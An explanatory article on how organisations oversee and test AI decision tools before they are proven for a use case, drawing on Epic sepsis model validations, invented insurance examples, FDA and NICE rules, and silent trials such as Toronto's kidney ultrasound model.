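# Human oversight of AI decisions before a system is proven reliable for its use

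## What it means to use an AI tool before it is proven

Human oversight of AI decisions is the practice of having people check what an AI system recommends, with the power to change the result. Hospitals, insurers and shops depend on it most when they first use software that nobody has yet shown to work on their own patients, policyholders or customers. The company that supplies the software is the vendor, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. Vendors usually provide test results from other places, but the best evidence that a tool works in a particular hospital comes from running it there. Someone therefore has to decide how to use the tool while there is still little evidence that it works there.

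A hospital looking for a study of its own AI tool in a similar hospital may well find none. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for peer-reviewed empirical studies of clinical AI after the development stage and included eighteen, only some of which observed a tool in live use. The review did not systematically search preprints, regulators' databases or vendors' documents, so more evidence exists than it counted.

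### Reliability belongs to a use case

A use case specifies one task, the population and setting it applies to, and how the output affects the decision. One example is warning nurses about sepsis in adults on the wards of one hospital, where an alert leads to a bedside check. "Sepsis prediction" alone is not a use case because it leaves out the population, the setting and the effect on the decision. Reliability is the share of cases in a use case that are decided correctly, by a definition of "correct" that the organisation fixed in advance. A reliability figure may no longer hold if the patients, the definition or what staff do with the output changes.

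The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

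Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

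Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the claim at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. It identified only 183 sepsis patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics. These were the patients an alert could help most.

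Epic's figure was not a miscalculation, according to Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by his university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. Epic's developers identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model that learns from such data can be credited with spotting patients whom doctors have already spotted, so the figure was a poor guide to whether the tool could help hospitals catch sepsis earlier. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

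Michigan's poor result does not fully generalize to other hospitals either. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine networked hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found an AUC of 0.83 for the original model and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. They consider that study open to serious bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff who watch more closely for sepsis also find milder cases.

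The same applies beyond sepsis. Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, describe a tool, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that detects neck fractures on scans. It caught about 90% of fractures in one large study, but only about 55% in a later evaluation under everyday conditions.

### The sepsis model since 2021

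The 2021 figures don't apply to the second version of Epic's product, released in November 2022. This version uses a different kind of model, defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital train it on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

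The sites needed very different settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to have sepsis. All four health systems had first tuned the model on local data, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that skips that step.

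Adoption of the new version has been slow. Dutta and colleagues report that, by Epic's own counts, 125 organisations were on the original and 78 were on the second version in May 2025. By August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second version in live use, and more than 100 organisations were still on the original.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, ran a silent trial of the second version on 198,494 encounters, keeping the scores hidden from clinicians, before considering whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues then graded the same scores and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

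What counts as one case matters just as much. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues silently tested an untuned copy of the second version at three Boston-area hospitals. Judged once per hospitalisation, by its highest score, it had an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. Judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an AUC of 0.62 and about 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch may care about the per-hospitalisation figures, but the hourly figures are closer to what a nurse who gets repeated alerts experiences.

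A tool is harder to test cleanly once a hospital relies on it. The four health systems in the larger study could not run both versions silently side by side because their staff already depended on the alerts. The study's definition of sepsis required cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. A live alert can therefore help a patient meet the definition, which would make the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

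### False alarms and missed cases

A false alarm is a case that the tool flags although the condition is absent. A missed case is one where the condition is present and the tool stays silent. The counts from Michigan in 2018–2019, with the remaining cells filled in by subtraction, look like this:

| Hospitalisations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 correct alerts | 6,128 false alarms | 6,971 |
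| No alert | 1,709 missed cases | 29,775 correctly silent | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Yet the model classified 80% of hospitalisations correctly. Software that never raised an alert would have been right for 93% of them, the share that involved no sepsis. For rare conditions, overall accuracy is almost useless by itself, so an organisation needs separate limits for each kind of error.

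Epic replied in 2021 that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but with the same scores it can only increase the number of missed cases, and the model already missed two thirds of cases at a threshold of 6.

Which error is worse depends on who bears the consequences. In the sepsis example, false alarms take up nurses' and doctors' time, and some patients get tests or antibiotics they don't need. A missed case harms a patient with sepsis if staff have come to assume that patients without an alert don't have it.

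An insurer might use software that recommends refusing certain health claims. A false alarm is then a valid claim marked for refusal, and the patient pays the bill or goes without care. A missed case is a payment the insurer did not owe, which costs the insurer and, through premiums, its other customers. The effects of these errors depend a good deal on how the insurer uses the output. If the software may only approve claims and passes every doubtful one to a person, its false alarms cause delay and extra work, but a person still decides whether to refuse.

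A shop may use facial recognition to check people at the door against a list of those it has banned. A false match can harm an innocent customer, whom a guard may follow, question or throw out in front of others. If the system misses someone on the list, that person may steal from the shop or attack its staff.

In the insurance and retail examples, the deployer loses money on missed cases, but false alarms affect outsiders, and it may learn of them only if someone complains. Hospital staff have the opposite problem, because false alarms interrupt them all day while nothing alerts them to missed cases. In both settings, informal impressions of how well a tool is working will be skewed.

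### What each form of review can prevent

Prior review means that a person checks the output before it takes effect. It is the only form of oversight that can stop a particular error from doing harm, provided the reviewer has the information, time and authority to disagree. It also adds delay, which can itself do harm. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Reviewers may also accept the output when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias.

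A less obvious limit is that people who review only the alerts, even every one of them, can catch false alarms but not missed cases. Perfect reviewers at Michigan, checking all 6,971 alerts, would have dismissed 6,128 false alarms but found none of the 1,709 cases the system missed. Doctors may have found many of those patients on their own, but not by reviewing alerts.

Retrospective review takes place after the output has taken effect. Reviewers can find missed cases because the outcome is often known by then. Whether a patient had sepsis, for example, is much clearer at discharge than on the first night. Organizations can also correct some errors at this stage. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim with interest, but it cannot give back the months a patient went without treatment, and a shop cannot undo a public accusation.

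Under sampled review, people check a randomly chosen share of outputs, before or after they take effect, to estimate how often the tool goes wrong. Most individual errors go uncaught. If Michigan had drawn a random 5% of the hospitalisations without an alert, reviewers would have read about 1,570 records and found roughly 85 missed cases. That would have been plenty to reveal that something was badly wrong, but some 1,600 other missed cases would have remained outside the sample.

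### Untested, uncertain and inadequate

People often use "not yet proven" to mean quite different things. The tool may be untested for the use case, whatever the vendor has shown elsewhere. The organisation may also have tested it and got uncertain results, or tested it and found it inadequate.

Telling a tool whose reliability is uncertain from one that is inadequate requires a target reliability, the level an organisation demands before it accepts a way of working. In a hypothetical example, the target is 95% and the tool gets 47 of 50 test cases right. That is 94%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between about 84% and 98%. More cases could show that the tool meets the target or that it falls short. If the tool instead gets 40 of the 50 right, the plausible range is about 67% to 89%, which is entirely below the target, so the tool is inadequate for that use.

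When a tool is untested or a result is uncertain, human review may limit the harm while the organisation collects the evidence it lacks, and can supply some of that evidence. Review does not serve this purpose for a tool that has already failed. Even a good reviewer does not necessarily make a poor tool safe. A reviewer who can be trusted to catch nearly all of its errors has to work out each case from scratch, so the tool contributes little except false alarms, and the reviewer still does not see the cases it never flags.

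If the vendor rebuilds an inadequate tool, or the hospital retrains it or confines it to other wards, that makes a new use case and the tool counts as untested again. Epic's second version deserved a fresh trial for that reason, and it has been much more accurate than the first. It is still uncertain whether it saves lives. Neither Dutta and colleagues nor Wong, Currey and colleagues measured its effect on deaths, and both call for research on that.

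### How many organisations use such tools, and how many test them

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their health record systems, up from 66% a year earlier, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Of the hospitals using it, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them. For bias, 74% had evaluated at least some models, and 57% had evaluated all or most. After introducing a model, 79% did some evaluation or monitoring.

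These are hospitals' own answers, from a survey with a 51% response rate, and 15% of the users did not know whether anyone had evaluated accuracy. For 2023, ONC puts the share that evaluated accuracy at 80%, while MedTech Dive, reporting on a *Health Affairs* study of the same survey, puts the share that evaluated their models at 61%. The lower figure may count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, a share ONC puts at 63%.

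For health insurers, the main source is a survey that sixteen US states ran through the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, from November 2024 to January 2025. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reports that 86 of 93 companies, or 92%, were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it, on a broad definition that includes fairly simple statistical models. Current users made up 84%, according to InsuranceERM's *NAIC survey finds 84% of US health insurers using AI and ML* (2025). Asked about testing, 69 companies told the regulators that they document the accuracy of their models' outcomes and 15 said they do not; 59 said they audit their models and 25 said they do not. These yes-or-no answers do not show whether a company tested each tool on its own claims before relying on it, or whether the tool passed. Hilton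 (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that state regulators were committed to piloting their own tool for evaluating insurers' AI in 2026, despite heavy criticism from trade groups.

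## Deciding whether a tool may be tried for a use case

Before trying a tool, an organisation can write down what the tool is for, what would count as success and what would make it stop the trial. This is easier to do honestly before anyone has spent much money, because a team that has already spent a lot will be tempted to find the results good enough. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $200,000 for building a single AI model into a hospital's work.

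### The use-case statement and the present standard

In an invented example, a home insurer is considering a tool that reads water-damage claims and recommends either "pay now" or "investigate further". The tool never refuses a claim. In its use-case statement, the insurer writes that the tool will handle water-damage claims of up to $10,000 on homes in one state. It will read the claim form, photographs and repair estimate before making its recommendation. An adjuster, the employee who assesses claims, will see the recommendation and make the decision.

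A vaguer statement, such as "AI for claims handling", would let a manager extend the tool to storm damage, or have it pay claims by itself, without anyone treating the change as a new use case.

The insurer in the invented example then defines a correct decision. "Pay now" is correct if the policy covers the damage and the file gave no good reason to hold the payment. "Investigate further" is correct if the file left open a question that could have changed what the insurer owed, even if the investigation finds nothing. Two senior adjusters apply this definition to closed claims without seeing the original decision. They need the definition before they see any results, because a convenient definition can make a weak tool look good, as happened when Epic used billing codes to produce its sepsis figures.

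The next step is to measure how well people do the task now. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, includes a comparison with the standard of care, such as clinicians' own decisions. A tool that gets 93% of cases right would be better than staff who get 88% right but worse than staff who get 97% right.

The invented insurer has its senior adjusters regrade about 2,200 closed claims, enough to estimate the share decided correctly to within roughly one percentage point. They find that adjusters decide 94% of claims correctly. Of every 1,000 claims, adjusters delay 40 that they should have paid at once and pay 20 that they should have investigated. The sample has to include claims that nobody disputed, because customers complain about delays but rarely about being paid too easily. A sample of complaints would miss nearly all the wrong payments.

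### Pricing the errors and setting the target

The invented insurer sets a target reliability of 95% for its adjusters and the tool working together. That allows 50 errors per 1,000 claims, 10 fewer than adjusters make now.

A single percentage counts all errors equally, which makes sense only if they cost about the same. Suppose a wrong payment costs $200 on average, because most of these claims are largely valid, and a wrongful delay costs $1,000, because a family waits in a wet house while the damage spreads. The table compares adjusters' present results with two possible results with the tool. All the figures are invented.

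| Per 1,000 claims | Wrongful delays | Wrong payments | Decided correctly | Cost if every error costs $1,000 | Cost if a wrong payment costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusters today | 40 | 20 | 94% | $60,000 | $44,000 |
| With the tool, result A | 45 | 5 | 95% | $50,000 | $46,000 |
| With the tool, result B | 20 | 60 | 92% | $80,000 | $32,000 |

When wrong payments cost little, result A meets the 95% target but does more harm than the adjusters do today. Result B misses the target by three percentage points but costs about a quarter less than today.

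One solution is to set the target in money. Going from 94% to 95% correct means one sixth fewer errors, so the target could be to cut today's cost of $44,000 by one sixth, to about $36,700. If the tool helped adjusters cut wrongful delays to 20, they could make up to 83 wrong payments and still meet that target. The tool and adjusters would then need to decide only about 90% of claims correctly.

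A cost ceiling depends heavily on prices that the insurer has partly guessed. The insurer could instead keep the 95% target and add a second limit of 40 wrongful delays per 1,000, the present rate. At worst, these limits allow 40 delays and 10 wrong payments, which would cost $42,000. That is below today's cost, and remains so as long as a delay costs at least as much as a wrong payment. The invented insurer adopts both limits.

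The costs of the two errors also affect how probable it should be that payment is correct before the tool recommends it. Let *p* be the probability that "pay now" is correct for a claim. Paying then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $200, and investigating has an expected cost of *p* × $1,000. The two are equal when *p* is 200/1,200, or about 17%. Above that point, paying has the lower expected cost, even when investigating is more likely to be correct. If both errors cost the same, the break-even point is 50%.

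No sensible insurer would pay claims that had only a 17% chance of being valid, because the $200 price of a wrong payment would no longer be accurate. That price is based on the few wrong payments adjusters make today. If customers learned that the insurer paid almost anything, they would send in more doubtful claims, and larger ones. Prices like these are reliable only for small changes from present practice.

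The break-even point also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. A wrongful delay might cost the insurer only $50 in complaint handling, with the family bearing the rest. At $50, the break-even point rises to 80%, and the tool would hold back many claims that it should recommend paying. The calculation works with either figure, so somebody has to decide openly to count the family's losses.

### Excluded cases and the result that ends the trial

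Some claims should stay out of the trial. The invented insurer excludes claims above $10,000, claims already under investigation for fraud, and claims from homes where someone is seriously ill or has nowhere else to stay. A delay for that last group would do far more harm than the $1,000 average. Adjusters handle the excluded claims as they did before.

The insurer should also record how many claims it excludes. Excluding hard cases is an easy way to raise a tool's reported accuracy, but it also reduces the tool's benefit, because a tool that handles only half the claims can save at most half the work.

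Finally, the insurer names the results that would end the trial. In the invented example, it stops if, after the planned number of test claims, the plausible range for the tool and adjusters together lies entirely below 95%. It also stops at once if adjusters working with the tool wrongly delay more than 60 of 1,000 claims in any month. If the true rate were 40 per 1,000, chance alone would hardly ever produce that many.

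### Federal review and hospital review in the United States

In US healthcare, the first check on a tool may come before any hospital buys it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA explains how it interprets this exemption in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

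Exempt software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

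To meet this last test, FDA recommends that developers state which users and patients the software is for, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it and what data they used. The software should also show the professional what is missing or unusual in each patient's record. The agency considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the test, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. People under time pressure are also more prone to automation bias.

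The urgency of a prediction affects how the agency regulates the software. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device, so a sepsis alert would probably remain one too. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined "time-critical", so the line between the two is still unclear.

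The exemption criteria concern what kind of software a tool is and whether a professional could check its recommendations, so a hospital should not take the exemption as evidence that the tool works. Exempt software can reach a hospital without the FDA having reviewed its accuracy, and the hospital's own decision may then be the only check. A professional who could check a recommendation also might not do so.

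The nearest thing to a national standard for the hospital's side of the decision is voluntary guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025). It comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which brings together hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance sets out seven elements of responsible use, including governance, data security and staff training.

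The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend that, before buying a tool, a hospital ask the vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it checked for bias, and whether it is willing to tune or validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. They also recommend that the hospital check a tool in use more often the closer it is to decisions about care. The questions are good, but the two organizations don't tell hospitals to set a target reliability, measure how their staff perform without the tool, or name a result that would make them stop using it. A hospital could therefore follow the guidance fully and still have no agreed way to tell that a trial had failed.

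*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for assessing or reporting on clinical AI and rated only 11.4% as methodologically rigorous, with validation matched to the intended use. Human oversight was the least covered of the ethical principles it examined, at 24.4%. But many of these frameworks are meant to help researchers report studies, so it would be unfair to expect all of them to help a hospital decide what to buy.

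### Stanford's assessments and their outcomes

Stanford Health Care has one of the more detailed hospital processes. Its data science team assesses whether proposed tools are fair, useful and reliable, hence the name FURM. The first stage covers what problem the tool addresses and what staff will do with its output. The second covers how to build it into the hospital's systems, and the third how to test and monitor it in use.

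In the first stage, the team simulates the whole workflow, including how many patients staff have time to act on. Accuracy figures don't account for this limit, and a tool that correctly flags 50 patients a day is of limited use to a clinic that can see ten. The team also projects costs and interviews clinicians, developers and patient representatives to find out where their interests conflict.

Callahan and colleagues report on the first six proposals to go through this stage:

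| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Advanced by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Sustains itself | Yes |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Sustains itself | Yes |
| Estimating coronary artery calcium from CT scans | About 5,800 | Sustains itself | No |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |
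| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Screening for a severe type of heart attack | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |

Most of these decisions depended on cost and the number of patients involved. The heart attack tool would have reached too few patients to justify its cost. The plan for cancer patients required hiring full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group. For sepsis, the projected cost of missed cases was so high compared with the benefit of correct alerts that the project would have needed outside funding. The team also noted that nobody had tested the sepsis model in a clinical setting, but did not give that as the reason for holding it back.

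The larger of the two projects that went ahead is administrative. The team considers its main ethical risk to be that better billing codes could raise patients' own costs. A process like this, which also ranks projects competing for the same budget, therefore gives a hospital only part of what it needs to decide whether a tool is safe enough to try.

### Insurance and retail

Insurers face looser expectations. More than 24 US states have adopted an NAIC model bulletin that sets baseline expectations for how insurers govern AI, according to Datos Insights' *AI Oversight Isn't a Yes-or-No Question*. Even with the bulletin and the evaluation tool that regulators planned to pilot in 2026, an insurer still has to make its own decision about a particular AI tool and a particular kind of claim.

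Datos Insights, a consultancy, advises insurers to list all their current and planned uses of AI and judge each on seven dimensions, including how bad a mistake is, who bears it and how hard it is to undo. The invented water-damage tool does fairly well on reversibility because it can't refuse anyone, but its delays can't be undone for the family living with them. The dimensions can help an insurer decide how closely people should supervise a tool, but they don't provide the current error rate that the tool would have to beat.

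Retail has no sector regulator like the FDA, so a shop largely sets its own conditions for trying a tool. General law still applies, but enforcement tends to come after the harm, as it did when the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

The same procedure works in a shop, and how strict it needs to be depends largely on the harm errors cause. If software orders the wrong amount of milk, the shop either throws some away or loses sales. The shop bears most of the loss and can correct the order the next day, so it can reasonably start with a light check. If software wrongly matches a customer to a list of banned people, the customer bears most of the harm. The shop has a commercial reason to give that harm too little weight, and no regulator reviews its judgment beforehand. It should at least find out how often its guards stop the wrong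 person without the software.

### Using a tool while the evidence comes in

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, can recommend a promising tool for a limited period while its maker gathers evidence, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. NICE calls this an early value assessment.

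NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (May 2025) did this for DERM, a tool made by Skin Analytics. GPs refer patients with suspicious skin marks to an urgent cancer pathway, where only about 6% turn out to have skin cancer. Staff photograph the mark through a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies it. If DERM labels it benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case.

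NICE allows NHS services to use DERM for three years, provided that Skin Analytics is generating the required evidence and the tool has regulatory approval. Services must monitor its accuracy. A health professional must also review the result for every patient with black or brown skin, because the main studies included almost no such patients. Some skin marks are outside DERM's use case, such as those on palms, soles or nails, or under hair. In Skin Analytics' own data, about a quarter of marks on the urgent pathway were ineligible.

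Without a second reader, dermatologists see only the marks that DERM flags, so they can't catch the ones it misses. Michigan's sepsis alerts had the same problem. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* therefore advises each new site to consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first, and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence". Neither NHS England nor NICE says how many cases a site needs to check to reach that confidence, or what error rate would rule out autonomous use, so a site should set both numbers before it starts.

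NICE reports an estimate that review by a second reader would raise the share of cancers caught from 95% to around 98%, or roughly two more cancers found if 60 of 1,000 patients have cancer. But at two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had recommended, which takes away much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

NICE can also end the arrangement early by withdrawing its guidance if the data are late or unlikely to settle the open questions, according to its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025). The plan's minimum standards list the kinds of evidence NICE needs, including accuracy and effects on workload, but don't set an accuracy figure that a tool must reach. The company is responsible for producing the evidence. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes this as an obligation on the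 company only, though NHS England recommends that hospitals help collect the data.

### Whether these decisions hold back useful tools

Checks like these can delay tools that would have helped people. DERM is a good test of this objection because NICE first proposed waiting. Its August 2024 draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS could use DERM at all. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, one respondent objected that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, the more dangerous skin cancers, were already on non-urgent pathways. The respondent thought that leaving this out may have distorted how the committee weighed risks and benefits. NICE acknowledged the unmet need, and nine months after the draft it allowed DERM to be used with conditions.

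Current care is also slow. In 2023/24 more than 650,000 people in England entered the urgent skin cancer pathway, and 120,000 of them did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the standard 28 days, according to NHS England.

Dermatologists also miss cancers. In one study that NICE considered, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97.0%. In another, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients in person caught 93.8%. Neither study was designed to show that the two were equally good, and the plausible ranges for DERM and dermatologists overlap in both, but the results are decent evidence that DERM is not much worse than the people it would partly replace. If NICE had required DERM to miss almost nothing, it would have set a standard that dermatologists don't meet.

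Saving time is a weaker reason for speed. In the second study, DERM correctly cleared 45.0% of patients without cancer, while dermatologists seeing them in person cleared 77.4%. DERM did about as well as dermatologists in a comparison where they worked from photographs, clearing 73.3% to their 71.9%. But estimates of how many patients without cancer dermatologists clear from photographs range from 35% to 84.3%, and NICE's external reviewers found that this figure largely determines whether DERM is worth its cost. The most important unknown was therefore how well people do the job now. A hospital without a photograph service might gain much of the benefit by setting one up, with or without the AI.

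Given that, it is a little surprising that in March 2026 NICE moved the comparison between DERM and dermatologists using photographs from essential to supporting evidence. This may be because, in its plan, NICE already rates the existing evidence on that point as good but indirect. NICE left its recommendations unchanged.

An organisation's own process can also become a bottleneck. Stanford's team had the staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month and hoped to bring three to five projects a year into use. An organisation can reduce the delay by matching the effort to the risk. When doctors wanted to try GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients' messages, the team assessed only the ethical questions so that a pilot could begin. Stanford later began to exempt minor uses such as transcribing video meetings, according to *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.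 The harm from wrongly turning down a tool is still hard to see, because nobody counts the patients it would have helped.

The invented insurer can at least estimate how many errors waiting would cause. Suppose that testing the tool takes a month and that every error counts equally. If the tool and adjusters together would be 95% accurate, waiting means 10 avoidable errors per 1,000 claims. If they would be only 91% accurate, going live at once adds 30. On these figures, skipping the test makes sense only if the insurer is more than 75% sure of the better result. It would need to be even surer in practice, because without a test the extra errors could continue long after the month was over.

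## Testing the tool on local cases before anyone acts on it

An organisation can run a silent trial, which hospitals also call shadow mode, to test a tool on its own cases without exposing anyone to the tool's mistakes. The tool runs on live cases, but nobody sees its output until the organisation later compares it with the correct answers. Mass General Brigham ran a silent trial of Epic's sepsis model.

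Testing on old records is faster and a sensible first step, but old records tend to be more complete than the data a tool receives on a busy day. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that a silent trial also tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical.

### Running a silent trial

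The organisation first freezes the tool's version and settings for the whole trial. If the tool changes partway through, the result is an average over two versions, and neither may be the one that goes live. Tools built on large language models have more parts to freeze. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that the model's provider may release a new version, the organisation may reword its instructions to the model, and the documents the tool draws on may change.

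Published studies often omit even the version number of the tool they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 131 studies of AI products that analyse images of the eye, and only 35 (27%) reported it.

Some researchers consider a single test of a frozen model increasingly unrealistic, because vendors keep updating their products. That is a good reason to keep the trial short and to repeat part of it after each update. The tool should still stay the same during the trial, so that the organisation knows which version its result describes.

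The next step is to connect the tool to the same live data it would use after launch, but it helps to check the installation first. The team behind PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, is shipping each model with ten benchmark exams so that a hospital can confirm its copy reproduces the developers' results. These exams can't show how the model handles the hospital's own images. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes silent mode as the stage after this check.

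The organisation then stores the output where staff can't see it. This protects patients from untested advice and prevents the output from influencing the outcomes it is judged by, as live sepsis alerts can. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted on admission how long children with heart conditions would stay. The hospital stored these predictions out of clinicians' sight for 1,052 admissions over six months.

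In that trial, the correct answer became available when the child went home. In most other uses, someone has to work it out, and that person must not know what the tool recommended. Otherwise they may lean towards the tool's answer, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

Finally, the organisation compares the two sets of answers, both overall and for each site and each group of patients or customers, because a good average can hide a serious weakness. El Arab and colleagues cite a study of a tool that scored high overall but had hidden failures in patients with abnormal bones and joints.

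### A model that failed its first silent trial

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to read ultrasound scans of infants with a swollen kidney. Some of these kidneys recover by themselves, and others have a blockage that needs surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on scans held back from its training data. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues then ran it on new patients between August and December 2020, without telling the clinical team its predictions (*The silent trial*, 2022). The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the model classified every kidney as blocked.

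The team suspected three causes: younger patients, a different balance of left and right kidneys, and images that looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When they saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, the AUC rose to 0.84 without any information about age or side.

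A difference in file format had therefore caused most of the failure. If the hospital had gone straight to live use, the model would have recommended surgery for every child. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that comparing the old and new populations before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. That seems right for the file format, which someone could have checked in an afternoon, but only if the team had known to look for it.

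The Toronto team then retrained the model on both sets of scans and tested the new version on a third set of 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model also used age and side.

### Published silent trials and the missing guidance

The broadest survey of this work is Tikhomirov and colleagues' *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, February 2026). They searched three databases for articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 they found. The trials took place in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology.

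Nearly all of the articles reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer reported checking the tool's output against the correct answer for patients in the setting where the tool ran, and how thoroughly they did so varied a lot. The articles also had relatively little on how people would interact with the tool or on involving the staff and patients it would affect. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says some trials used measures that "weren't clinically useful".

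Silent trials still had no formal guidelines when the review came out. An international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is developing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, worked on the Toronto trial. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, she calls the silent trial at SickKids the "algorithm graveyard" because so many models fail there.

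CANAIRI wants silent trials to cover much more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists data security, fit with the daily workflow, the choice of risk thresholds, fairness to local groups and patient involvement. The Toronto trial did some of this. The team gave families a questionnaire, and 68% of the 44 who answered supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor.

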